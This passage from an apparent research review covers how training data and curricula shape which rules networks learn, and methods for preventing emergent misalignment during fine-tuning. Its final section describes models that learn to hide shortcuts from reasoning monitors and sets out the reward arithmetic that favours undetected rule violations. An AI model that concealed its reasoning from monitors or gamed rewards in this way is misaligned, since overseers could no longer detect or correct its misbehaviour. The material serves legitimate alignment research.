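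With k permutations of each kind, a transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can solve the task much like the associative algorithm does, with each layer doubling the length of the chain worked out so far. But Wang and colleagues prove that this solution is very hard to learn from full-length chains alone. Their proof covers methods that learn from averages over the training data, a standard theoretical model of gradient descent. For such methods, the number of examples or the amount of computation needed grows exponentially with k, even though about kN log N examples contain enough information in principle. This is because a partly correct solution gives essentially no better answers than a wrong one, so training has no signal to guide it toward the full solution.

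Shorter chains provide that signal. If training starts with chains of length 1 and then moves on to 2, 4, 8 and so on, each stage teaches one more layer, and the number of examples needed grows only polynomially, roughly as k⁴N⁶ in the proof. Mixing all these lengths from the start also works. A layer gets a useful learning signal only once the layer before it has learned its part, so the network learns the lengths in order without a schedule.

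In an experiment, a standard transformer learned chains of length 4 when trained on a mixture of lengths 1, 2 and 4, but failed when trained on length 4 alone. The proofs use a simplified transformer with some weights fixed in advance to suit the doubling solution. They therefore show that easier examples can make this solution learnable, but not that a network would learn it instead of another learnable solution.

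*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* reaches a similar conclusion for a broader class of problems that includes state tracking and modular arithmetic. Splitting long sequences into shorter ones, learning those, and combining the solutions greatly reduces the supervision needed.

An easy-to-hard order is not always enough. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026), transformers had to compute the parity of a hidden subset of bits, which could include more bits in each of 20 phases. Models that had to answer immediately got steadily worse over the phases. Models on the same schedule that could also produce a growing number of intermediate tokens before answering stayed almost perfect throughout.

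### Subtask examples in the prompt

Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, put the easier examples into the same sequence as the hard task. Their transformers had to learn the double exponential:

b^(a^x) modulo 59

The numbers a and b changed from sequence to sequence, and the network had to infer them from examples of x and the answer. In the curriculum condition, each sequence began with examples of a^x, then gave examples of b^x and ended with the double exponential. In the other condition, each sequence contained only one kind of task. Both conditions used the same kinds of examples and gave them the same weight, so the main difference was whether the subtasks and the full task appeared in the same sequence.

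The network cannot solve the full task by inserting the answer to one subtask into the other. For example, let the modulus be 7 instead of 59, with a = 3, b = 5 and x = 2. The first subtask gives 3² = 9, which is 2 modulo 7. Using 2 as the exponent gives 5², which is 4 modulo 7, but the correct answer is 5⁹, which is 6. Powers of 5 modulo 7 repeat every six steps, so the network has to reduce the exponent 9 modulo 6, which gives 3, and 5³ is 6 modulo 7. The subtask examples help the network identify a and b, but it still has to calculate a different intermediate value.

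Networks trained with the curriculum could often answer the first double-exponential question before seeing any example of that task, even for new combinations of a and b. Networks trained without it had no information about a and b at their first question, but also became fairly accurate after enough examples. Networks could therefore learn either approach to the later questions, and the training sequences influenced which one they used.

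Lee and colleagues varied how the 24 examples in each sequence were divided between the subtasks and the full task. With ten examples of each subtask and four of the full task, linear probes could read the intermediate value and b throughout the final part, most clearly in the fifth and sixth of eight layers. With four of each subtask and 16 of the full task, the probes could read them well at the first question but much less well afterwards. The network in this case seems to use the subtasks for its first answer and then rely more on examples of the full task. The change between these extremes was gradual, which suggests that networks can mix the two approaches.

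To test whether the networks relied on the subtasks, Lee and colleagues also gave them misleading ones. The first two parts of the sequence used one pair of numbers and the last part used another. Networks trained with ten examples of each subtask failed on the last part and did not improve as they saw more examples of the full task, while those trained with four improved slightly. This shows that the networks trained with ten depended heavily on the subtasks, but not which calculation they performed. The team trained with only two data seeds and notes that causal tests inside the networks are still missing.

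The division of the examples also changed what the networks learned first. With 16 examples of the full task, they learned to infer it from those examples before they learned the subtasks. With only four, they learned the subtasks first, and their accuracy on the full task rose soon afterwards.

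## Which cue a pretrained language model relies on

Li and colleagues taught some of their models parity, a shortcut that partly determines the answer, and those models then used it. But a language model trained on ordinary text represents many features of a sentence, and it may not use the one its developers intended.

In a well-known example, BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, was fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence implies another. It concluded from "the lawyer followed the judge" that the judge followed the lawyer, because the two sentences contain the same words. Yet Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) point out in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* that a classifier can tell who did what to whom from BERT's representations with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Matching words was easier, and it gave the right answer for 90 per cent of the training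 pairs that shared their words in this way.

### A grammatical cue and a surface cue

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, built a test for such choices. They fine-tuned language models to sort sentences into two classes, using training data in which a grammatical cue and a surface cue always predicted the same label. Then they tested the models on sentences in which the cues disagreed. In one task, the grammatical cue was whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and the surface cue was whether the sentence contains the word "the". These simplified sentences show the design:

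| Use | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" | Contains "the" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The cats who eat fish are purring. | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Training | Some cats who are eating fish purr. | No | No | 0 |
| Test | Some cats who eat fish are purring. | Yes | No | 1 |
| Test | The cats who are eating fish purr. | No | Yes | 0 |

A model that looks for "the" gets every training sentence right and every test sentence wrong. Looking for any word ending in "-ing" doesn't work either, because all four sentences contain one. The model has to identify the main verb. The real test sentences also followed different templates from the training sentences, so models couldn't succeed by recognising a template. The team paired four grammatical cues with five surface cues, such as sentence length and title case, to make 20 tasks.

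They summarised each result in a linguistic bias score, which is the correlation between the model's answers and the grammatical labels on the test sentences. It is 1 if the model always follows the grammatical cue, −1 if it always follows the surface cue, and 0 if it favours neither. When both classes are equally common and the model makes equally many errors in each, the score is:

linguistic bias score = 2 · (share of answers that follow the grammatical cue) − 1

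A model that follows the grammatical cue 90 per cent of the time therefore scores 0.8.

The models were 13 versions of RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT. The team pretrained 12 of them, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. The 13th was the publicly released base model, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

### Representing a cue and preferring it

A model can prefer one cue to another only if it can detect both. Warstadt and colleagues tested whether models could detect each of nine cues, using control tasks in which only that cue predicted the label. Most models scored almost perfectly. The main exceptions were models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words, which had trouble detecting adjectives and telling constructions such as "eager to sleep" from "likely to sleep". The team excluded results from any model that scored below 0.7 on a relevant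 control.

When the training data fit both kinds of cue, the models pretrained on up to a billion words mostly followed the surface cues. Only the released model followed the grammatical cues with some regularity, and even it often chose the surface cue. One million words of pretraining were enough for a model to detect two of the four grammatical cues, and 100 million for all four, but a general preference for grammatical cues appeared only between 1 billion and 30 billion words.

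The size of this gap is uncertain at both ends. At the lower end, the controls involved fine-tuning the whole network on thousands of sentences, so they show only that a model can readily learn to detect a cue, not that pretraining had already produced a representation of it. At the upper end, the result depends on a single model, which other researchers had pretrained on a wider range of texts as well as on more words.

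The choice also depended on the surface cue. Most models ignored sentence length but relied heavily on title case. The released model usually ignored the word "the", although that word predicted every training label.

### How a few examples changed the choice

Warstadt and colleagues then replaced 0.1, 0.3 or 1 per cent of the training sentences with sentences in which the cues disagreed, and labelled these by the grammatical cue. In a training set of 10,000 sentences, that is 10, 30 or 100.

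| Words in pretraining | Share of such sentences at which the grammatical cue began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Did not fully switch, even at 1 per cent |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3 and 1 per cent |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent |
| About 30 billion | Already partly switched at 0 per cent |

The 12 smaller models all learned from the same kinds of text, so this trend is better evidence for the effect of more pretraining than the comparison with the released model is.

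Counterexamples can also stop a model from relying on one cue without making it rely on the other. In one task, the grammatical cue was an irregular past-tense verb such as "slept", and the surface cue was title case. The released model needed only 10 counterexamples to adopt the grammatical cue, while the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100 to do so reliably. The models pretrained on 1 million words eventually stopped relying on title case but never adopted the grammatical cue.

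### Why the easier cue tends to win

Lovering and colleagues proposed that which cue a model relies on depends on how easily it can extract each cue and on how much training data contradicts the wrong one. They measured ease of extraction by minimum description length, the number of bits needed to send the correct labels to someone who already has the inputs and trains a classifier on the labels received so far. The faster the classifier learns, the fewer bits the remaining labels require. Two cues that a classifier can identify equally accurately may therefore have very different description lengths.

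In their simplest experiment, a small network classified sequences of ten numbers, and the misleading cue was the presence of the number 2. When the true rule was the presence of the number 1, which is just as easy to detect, the network learned it even if only 0.1 per cent of training examples contradicted the misleading cue. The network failed to properly learn a harder rule, that the first and last numbers are equal, even when a large share of the examples contradicted the cue. This rule's description length was about a thousand times the cue's. The team found the same relationship in 20 grammar tasks with pretrained models, including BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2.

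Other work supports this account. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found that when several cues predict the label, networks tend to favour the one easiest to decode before training, sometimes even if a harder cue is more reliable. According to *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a classifier built on a network that has learned both an easy and a hard feature still relies more on the easy one when both predict the label well. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) found a similar bias towards easier features when models are trained with rewards.

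Researchers who want a model to use a certain cue therefore need to make it easier to extract than competing cues, or provide evidence against them. They can also try to suppress the unwanted cue inside the network. Pretraining on more text seems to make grammatical cues easier to use, but this approach is expensive and indirect.

### Formal languages before natural language

A more targeted approach is to train a network on artificial data with a chosen structure before it sees any text. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023), in *Injecting structural hints*, did this with networks the size of the smallest GPT-2. Each network first learned one of four artificial languages with 500 symbols, and then learned English, Japanese or Basque from Wikipedia:

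- In the nested language, every bracket closes before the one that encloses it, as in ( [ ] ).
- In the crossing language, pairs may overlap, as in ( [ ) ]. The distances between partners follow the same distribution as in the nested language.
- In the repetition language, every ten random symbols appear twice in a row.
- In the random language, the symbols have no structure.

For all three natural languages, the crossing language prepared the networks best, followed by the nested, repetition and random languages. Adding 1 per cent of crossing brackets to the nested language lowered perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, by an average of 5 points, and adding 10 per cent lowered it by 9. The artificial symbols had no counterparts in the Wikipedia text, so the networks must have carried over something more general than knowledge of particular words.

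*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) added a comparison with networks that had no preparation. Training first on random symbols was worse than no preparation, so doing better than random symbols is not enough to show a benefit. Crossing brackets did better than both no preparation and the same amount of additional natural text. With them, a model with a billion weights needed 33 per cent fewer tokens in total to reach the same prediction error as it did without preparation. A language in which each string is followed by a copy of itself did not reduce the error.

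The team also looked for signs that the network reused what it had learned from the brackets. They identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for the bracket task, then trained the full network on text. Afterwards, the network performed better with only these heads than with only the other half or a random half. These heads were therefore still important, though their function may have changed. Training on brackets first improved the network's grammatical judgements overall but made some kinds worse.

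### Procedurally generated data

In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained models on the output of other simple algorithms, such as sorting symbols or removing duplicates. After a small amount of this data, models reached the usual prediction error with 55 per cent of the natural-language data, 67 per cent of the code or 86 per cent of the mathematics. Models with up to 1.3 billion weights also improved. The team replaced the token embeddings with random ones before training on text or code, so the benefit must have come from the inner layers. In Jia's experiments with modular addition, by contrast, inner layers helped only when copied together with an input or output table. Many procedural tasks treat all symbols alike, which may make the inner layers less dependent on particular embeddings.

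An earlier study by Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025), *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, found that the same pretraining can leave both useful and harmful structure in a network. They trained small transformers to repeat their input, then to look up an item in a long list. Networks that kept all their weights from the first task reached 18.8 per cent accuracy on the second, while those that kept only the attention layers reached 99.0 per cent.

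The researchers also shuffled the weights within each layer, which preserves their sizes but destroys their arrangement. This removed most of the benefit for looking up items, but part of the benefit for language modelling remained. Some of the improvement in language modelling may therefore come from better-scaled weights, much as limiting the weight norm alone made Howe's networks generalise sooner.

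*Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the content of the preparation matters. Some models first learned to simulate a stack, a memory that always removes the newest item. Other models trained on the same sequences of operations, but with answers for a queue, which removes the oldest item. For example, after adding A and B, removing one item and adding C, a stack contains A and C, while a queue contains B and C.

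After pretraining on text and fine-tuning, the models first trained on stacks were better at questions that require several facts in sequence. On one benchmark, the smaller of two model sizes gained 3.9 points on a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct answers. The stack models showed no consistent advantage on questions that require comparing separate facts. The models first trained on queues did worse than models that skipped this first step. All these models predicted ordinary text about equally well, so prediction error would not have revealed the difference.

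The effect of stack training also depended on when it happened. It helped most at the beginning, less partway through the text training, and not at all afterward. Stack training after the text may fail partly because it disturbs what the model has learned from text, with no further text training to repair the damage. The benefit of early stack training lasted through 2.7 billion tokens of text in a model with 135 million weights, but it is unclear whether it would survive the much longer training of current large models.

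### Changing the bias without changing the data

An inductive bias can also come from the network's design. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (November 2026) changed the activation functions, the curves that neurons apply to their inputs. They learned two curves from one kind of data, froze them, and trained new models whose other weights started out random. The curves consist of only 128 numbers, but they improved results on all seven datasets when the new model was trained on the same dataset the curves were learned from. Curves learned from mathematics questions worked worse than standard ones on natural language, while those learned from language worked about as well as standard ones on mathematics.

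Curves learned from scrambled text worked very poorly, so the useful curves must reflect more than how often each symbol occurs. The experiments covered more than 6,000 models with 40 to 120 million weights, and measured how well those models learn a kind of data, not which of two cues those models use.

### When a seeded feature should win

The formal-language and procedural studies have the same limitation. They show that suitable early training can make later learning faster or better, but none trained a model on ambiguous data and then tested it on examples where the cues disagree, as Warstadt and colleagues did. The practice tasks of Li and colleagues remain more direct evidence that early training can determine which of two solutions a model learns.

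Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, offer a reason to expect such an effect for cues, at least in a very simple network in which each input feature has its own path to the output. Many combinations of weights may fit the fine-tuning data. If the network's initial weights are small and lie mostly in the first layer, training approaches the combination that minimises:

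penalty = Σ (weight of feature i after fine-tuning)² / |weight of feature i after pretraining|

Suppose a grammatical cue and a surface cue agree on every fine-tuning example, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data. If pretraining gave the grammatical cue a weight of 4 and the surface cue a weight of 1, the penalty is lowest when the grammatical cue gets 0.8 and the surface cue gets 0.2. The network then follows the grammatical cue when the two disagree. The grammatical cue has this advantage because the pretraining task relied on it more strongly, so training that merely exposes a network to a feature may not be enough to make the network favor it.

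With very large initial weights, the denominator no longer has an effect, and the network gives each cue a weight of 0.5 whatever it learned in pretraining. Anguita and colleagues found that the size of the initial weights also affected fine-tuning in image classifiers, although they did not test competing cues there. Whether a network relies on a seeded feature may therefore depend on the scale of its weights as well as the choice of practice task.

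## Shaping concepts during fine-tuning as an alignment method

When developers fine-tune a language model to behave well, the training data may fit both the rule they intend and one they don't. The tests with grammatical and surface cues had the same ambiguity.

Researchers have studied this problem mostly through emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned a model to answer programming requests with code that contained hidden security flaws, and it also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Such data fits both a narrow rule, to write insecure code when asked for code, and a broad one, to be malicious in general. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, mention one explanation for why models often learn the broad rule: it takes smaller changes to the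 weights and is a more stable solution.

The narrow rule in these experiments is itself undesirable, but it stands in for a useful task whose training data also carries an unwanted trait. Researchers can then measure separately how well the model learns the task and how far the trait spreads.

### Removing a concept during training

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025. It assumes that a concept such as malice corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, and that the activations lie further along this direction when the concept is present. The method has four steps:

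1. Use interpretability tools to find directions that represent unwanted concepts.
2. During fine-tuning, remove the part of the activations that lies along those directions.
3. Calculate the error and update the weights with that part missing.
4. After training, run the model normally, with nothing removed.

For a single direction d of length 1, step 2 replaces the activations h with:

h′ = h − (h · d) d

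If h = (3, 4) and d = (1, 0), then h · d = 3 and h′ = (0, 4). The first value of h′ is 0 whatever the weights are. Increasing the first value of h therefore can't reduce the error, so training has no signal to strengthen the concept there, and the later layers have to learn the task without it. The removal stops when training ends, so the finished model should still be able to use the concept where needed, for instance to recognise malicious code.

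Casademunt and colleagues tested the method on three fine-tuning tasks. On emergent misalignment, it reduced misaligned answers about tenfold without hurting performance on the training task. The method can fail if other directions also represent the concept, because training can then strengthen those instead.

A much simpler alternative is to stop training early. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) followed several large models as they learned to write insecure code over 40 training steps. In the seven runs that led to emergent misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93 per cent of the task before the misalignment appeared, though in one run they had learned only 75 per cent. According to the paper, CAFT offers a better trade-off between learning the task and avoiding misalignment, but requires separate interpretability work for each model. With early stopping, developers can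 pick the right moment only if their tests detect the misbehaviour.

### Adding the unwanted trait instead

Preventative steering does the opposite. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced it in 2025 together with persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as "evil". To find the evil vector, researchers have the model answer the same questions under two instructions, one to be evil and one to be helpful. They keep the questions on which both instructions worked, average the activations over each answer, and subtract:

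e = average over questions of (h_evil − h_helpful)

During fine-tuning, they add this vector to the activations in one layer, with a strength α:

h′ = h + αe

The researchers add the direction for an evil trait to the model's activations during fine-tuning and stop afterward. A simplified example shows how this can prevent the trait. Suppose the model fits the training answers best when its activations measure 5 along the trait's direction, and it starts at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they produce 5. If the researchers add 5, the weights can stay at 0, and the trait disappears when the addition stops. If they add 8, the weights have to learn −3, which leaves the finished model further from the trait than the original.

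CAFT would hold the measurement at 0 throughout. Both methods remove the benefit of strengthening the trait through the weights. Preventative steering lets the model fit the training answers with the trait present, so training does little to make it encode the trait elsewhere. Under CAFT, the trait would still help to fit the answers, so the model may learn to represent it another way. However, preventative steering trains the model in an artificial state that it won't be in after training.

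Kaczér and colleagues independently tested preventative steering on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on flawed code or bad legal, medical or security advice. They also tried adding 5 per cent ordinary, harmless examples to the training data, choosing answers that were much harder for deliberately misaligned models to predict than for the aligned model. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions (broad) and to new questions from the training domain (narrow).

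| Training data | Broad, no defence | Broad, steering | Broad, extra data | Narrow, no defence | Narrow, steering | Narrow, extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 51.6 | 51.3 | 52.8 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 22.7 | 3.9 | 21.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 51.7 | 29.7 | 52.4 |
| Security | 26.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 16.8 | 6.2 | 18.2 |

Steering cut broad misalignment by an average of 96.6 per cent, and the extra data cut it by 94.3 per cent. But steering made the model learn the narrow rule instead of the broad one only on code. On legal advice, it largely kept the model from learning either. The extra data preserved the narrow behaviour in all four cases, much as a few counterexamples made Warstadt's models switch cues. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences between the two defences mean little.

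Steering failed under reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own answers. A smaller Qwen model solved 66.3 per cent of a set of mathematics problems before training and 90.7 per cent after training without steering. When the evil vector was added during training, the model solved 66.0 per cent at low strength and 38.3 per cent at the strength used in the other tests. A likely reason is that in reinforcement learning the model writes its own training answers while the vector is distorting its activations, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning the answers are fixed in advance.

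### Penalising selected features

*BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) penalises the model for strengthening a concept, rather than removing or adding one. The candidate concepts come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents the model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on bad financial advice until it became broadly misaligned, and noted which features had changed most from the original model. To count as a cause of the misbehaviour, a feature had to make the original model misbehave when strengthened and make the misaligned model behave better when reversed. They kept the 20 features with the strongest effects among those that left the answers coherent.

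In a new fine-tuning run, they compared each feature's activity z with its activity z_base in a frozen copy of the original model. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is:

penalty = max(0, z − z_base)²

If a feature's original activity is 2 and its new activity is 5, the penalty is 9. If the new activity is 1, there is no penalty. For features that fall with misalignment, decreases are penalized instead of increases. The total loss is the ordinary training loss plus λ times the sum of these penalties, where λ sets their strength.

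Without the penalty, 40 per cent of the model's answers to general prompts were misaligned, compared with 21 per cent at λ = 1,000 and 2.8 per cent at λ = 100,000. Features found with financial advice also worked on other training data. On average across six kinds of bad advice and flawed code, one setting cut misalignment by 93 per cent and weakened the narrow behaviour by only 4 per cent.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that their method gave a better trade-off than preventative steering and three other defences. They did not compare it with the carefully chosen extra data that did best in the tests by Kaczér and colleagues, so it is unclear whether working on internal features works better than improving the data.

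### Looking for unwanted concepts in the training data

All these methods require developers to know which concept to target. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) look for candidate concepts before training starts. They study Dolci, an open dataset in which each prompt has two answers, one marked as preferred. Developers use such pairs to teach a model which kinds of answers to give.

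The team trained a sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B, grouped features that tend to occur together, and calculated which groups were more active in the preferred answers, expecting training to strengthen them. When they trained the model on Dolci and compared its answers before and after, the predictions explained about 90 per cent of the variation in how much the feature groups changed. Predictions tied to a particular kind of prompt explained 58 per cent. Many of those kinds of prompt made up only about 0.1 per cent of the data.

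The search turned up preferred answers that complied with unsafe requests and answers that flattered users with speculative ideas about physics. Tests with harmful prompts confirmed that training on the dataset weakened the model's safeguards.

To decide what to do about such concepts, Bhalla and colleagues start from a standard result about training with rewards. If the training also penalises moving too far from the original model, the best possible model gives a response y to a prompt x with probability:

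π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here π₀ is the original model, r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies the odds of a response over its rival by about 2.7. Suppose 0.4 of that advantage comes from the response's formatting. Subtracting that 0.4 leaves 0.6, and the factor falls to about 1.8. The model still learns the rest of the preference, but the reward no longer favors the formatting.

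Subtracting a concept's score from the reward in this way is called reward shaping. The paper presents three other techniques as ways to get the same result. Data filtering removes the examples or tokens that carry the concept. Inoculation prompting adds an explicit request for the concept during training, so that the model learns the concept as a response to the request. Activation steering adds the concept's direction, as preventative steering does. On this account, CAFT is another way to get that result.

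In a controlled test, the team rewrote 5 per cent of the training examples to teach Llama-3.1-8B traits such as cheerfulness, overconfidence or a habit of mentioning goblins. The techniques greatly reduced these traits in most cases. Removing individual tokens worked less well for broad traits, which don't depend on particular words.

### Building the concepts in from the start

The methods above search for concepts that training happened to produce. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) at the company Guide Labs instead trained a model, Steerling-8B, to use labelled concepts from the beginning. They first built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and trained an annotator that labelled over a trillion tokens of text with them.

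Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens instead of predicting one token after another. Between its transformer layers and its output, the designers inserted a module that expresses the activations as a sum of concepts. The score for each possible token is therefore also a sum:

score = contributions of the labelled concepts + contribution of everything else

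Users can see how much each concept contributed to a word, and strengthen or suppress the concept without retraining the model.

The module makes up 4 per cent of the weights. After training on 1.35 trillion tokens, the model came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. In smaller models trained with and without the module over a thousandfold range of compute, the penalty for adding it stayed small and roughly constant. As compute increased, the models predicted concepts more accurately and relied on them more.

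This makes it easier to find and change a concept, but developers can inspect only the last step of the computation. The transformer layers below the module determine which concepts are active, and the design does not constrain how they do so. Information that fits no label can still reach the output through the remaining part of the sum. A model could therefore produce a sensible list of concepts using an algorithm that its developers did not intend.

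### The premises of a general method

The case for steering what models learn through their concepts rests on four premises:

- The representations available to a model during training affect which rule it learns.
- Developers can identify the representation that matters.
- They can change it without unwanted side effects.
- The effect persists in larger models and under further training.

There is good evidence that representations affect learning. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised random features instead of the 20 they had selected, the benefit largely disappeared, just as random groupings did not help Howe's networks. Scrambling which features the penalty held down and which it held up also weakened the benefit. The benefit therefore depends on the content of the features, not merely on constraining the model.

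Discouraging one rule doesn't ensure that the model learns the intended one. Some of the models that Warstadt and colleagues trained stopped following title case without adopting the grammatical cue. Likewise, a low rate of misaligned answers shows which rule a model no longer follows on the test questions, but several other rules may produce the same answers. Even a shared representation can support different algorithms, such as the Clock and the Pizza.

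### Finding the right concept

The search by Ustaomeroglu and Qu started from a model that had already become misaligned, so developers can use such a method only for failures they have seen or can provoke. The transfer from financial advice to other domains eases this limit, because one known failure may reveal features behind related ones. But all six domains involved the same kind of failure, in which a learned bad behavior spreads to other situations.

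A direction found in a model can still work after fine-tuning changes the model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) took an honesty direction from Llama-3.3-70B, then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice, which raised the share of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. Steering the fine-tuned model along the old direction raised its score on an honesty test from 46.2 to as much as 79.4 per cent, compared with 56.3 per cent before fine-tuning. Even with steering, at least 20.8 per cent of its answers were still misaligned, because dishonesty was only part of the problem.

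Behaviours that combine several concepts are harder to isolate. Bhalla and colleagues tried to stop their model from learning four behaviours that depended on the type of prompt, including flattery about physics and invented links on sensitive topics. The best intervention reduced all four on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable. The model also kept some tendency to write questionable fan fiction even after the team filtered out matching examples. They suspect it kept learning this from related examples elsewhere in the data.

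Flattery was hard to change for another reason. The model already flattered users a lot before this stage of training, and the new data barely changed that. Reward shaping could return the model to its earlier level but not much below it, and very strong shaping damaged its general abilities. These methods can prevent a model from learning something more easily than they can remove what it has already learned.

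### Side effects

Targeted methods interfere less with other learning than general ones do. Kaczér and colleagues tested this with algebra problems in which the operation signs had swapped meanings. A general penalty for departing from the original model's answers kept Qwen from learning to solve these at all, while preventative steering did not interfere. On questions in Faroese, the steered model answered 48.8 per cent correctly, compared with 41.6 per cent for an ordinarily trained model.

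BLOCK-EM's strongest setting made 12 per cent of answers incoherent. Part of the damage seems to have come from the layers after the penalised one, which were free to adapt. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze those layers, misalignment fell from 38 to 3 per cent and incoherence stayed close to its usual level.

Related concepts are a harder problem, because the calculation that justifies reward shaping assumes that the concepts are statistically independent. Bhalla and colleagues tested this with five formatting habits that a program can count exactly: bold text, dashes, emojis, horizontal lines and tables. When they targeted one habit at a time, most methods reduced the others too, which suggests that these methods had found a general direction for decorated text. Features from a sparse autoencoder were more selective but reduced the targeted habit less, perhaps because the autoencoder splits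 a habit such as bold text into several features.

This kind of spillover is harmless for emojis but might not be for traits closer to safety. Suppressing flattery, for example, could also suppress politeness or justified agreement, and researchers would notice only if they tested for it.

### Larger models and longer training

In experiments by Bhalla and colleagues, reward shaping restored safeguards in four models with between 7 and 70 billion weights. It was the only technique that fairly consistently made models refuse more harmful requests without making them refuse more harmless ones. This is encouraging evidence that the method can work across model sizes, although leading models also go through much longer and more varied training.

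When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for several passes through the data instead of one, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. They considered three explanations: the features might have changed meaning, the later layers might have learned to work around the penalty, or the model might have encoded the misbehaviour in other features.

Misalignment still returned when the later layers were frozen, so changes to those layers were not needed for it. The autoencoder still described the activations well, which makes it less likely that the features had changed meaning. In another test, patching the original model's activations at the penalised layer into the misaligned model for every token it wrote removed the misalignment. The misalignment therefore came from other features in or before that layer. When the researchers searched again and penalised the new features along with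 the old ones, misalignment stayed lower.

In that result, the defence stayed in place during training. Developers may also apply a defence first and hope that it still works after someone else fine-tunes the model. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested whether harmless fine-tuning could protect a model from later harmful fine-tuning. Training GPT-4.1 in self-recognition first reduced all four measures of misalignment after the harmful fine-tuning. But on Qwen2.5-32B, two other kinds of harmless fine-tuning led to worse misalignment when the model was later trained on risky financial advice, although the same two had been the most effective at repairing a model that was already misaligned. Whether an intervention helps can therefore depend on whether it comes before or after the harmful data.

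### When a signal becomes a target

A further objection applies even if all four premises hold. Developers want to read a model's internal state or written reasoning to detect misbehaviour. If they also train the model to make what they read look good, the model may learn to change those signs and keep misbehaving. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger thezvi concludes that developers should train only on a model's final output and never on the method they use to detect misbehaviour.

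Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the incentive behind this. Suppose breaking a safety rule earns a model 10 extra points, and a monitor that catches it imposes a penalty of 50. If the monitor catches 30 per cent of violations, the expected penalty is 15, which is more than the model gains. If the model learns to evade the monitor so that it catches only 10 per cent, the expected penalty drops to 5, and breaking the rule raises the model's expected score. More training can then make the model less safe. A better monitor helps, but in Baum's view it doesn't remove the incentive.

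Google found evidence of such an effect in a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of related terms, fell by 61 per cent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of the model's shortcuts that went unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

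If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26 per cent as the signs of them, the number that the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant, which Google takes as evidence that the pressure caused the decline. The run was small and not part of any released model.

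The effect may depend on how much optimisation developers apply. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that adding a monitor of the written reasoning to the reward could produce more capable and better aligned models under light optimisation. With more optimisation, models learned to hide their intentions.

A model can often carry out the steps in its written reasoning without writing them down, so leaving out a sentence about a shortcut may not affect its performance. An internal feature that takes part in the computation is harder to give up, because the model has to find another way to do the same work. The experiments with longer training show that a model can find one, though this took more training than becoming misaligned did.

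The methods also differ in how directly they reward a model for changing the signal. BLOCK-EM includes the measured activity of the features in the loss, so moving the misbehaviour to other features lowers the loss immediately. CAFT and preventative steering don't score the model on such a measurement, but they can still distort the signal. When Bhalla and colleagues used steering to strengthen refusals, the refusal direction lost some of its influence on the trained model. They got better results by adding the direction only while the model processed the rejected answers, some of which contained the refusals that training discouraged.

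One sensible precaution is to keep some measurements out of training and use them only for testing. Ustaomeroglu and Qu could still find the features behind the returning misalignment by repeating their search on the retrained model, so the information had moved but not disappeared. That search worked because the misalignment already showed in the model's answers. It would be harder to know where to look in a model that behaved well on every available test.

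## How to check which algorithm was learned

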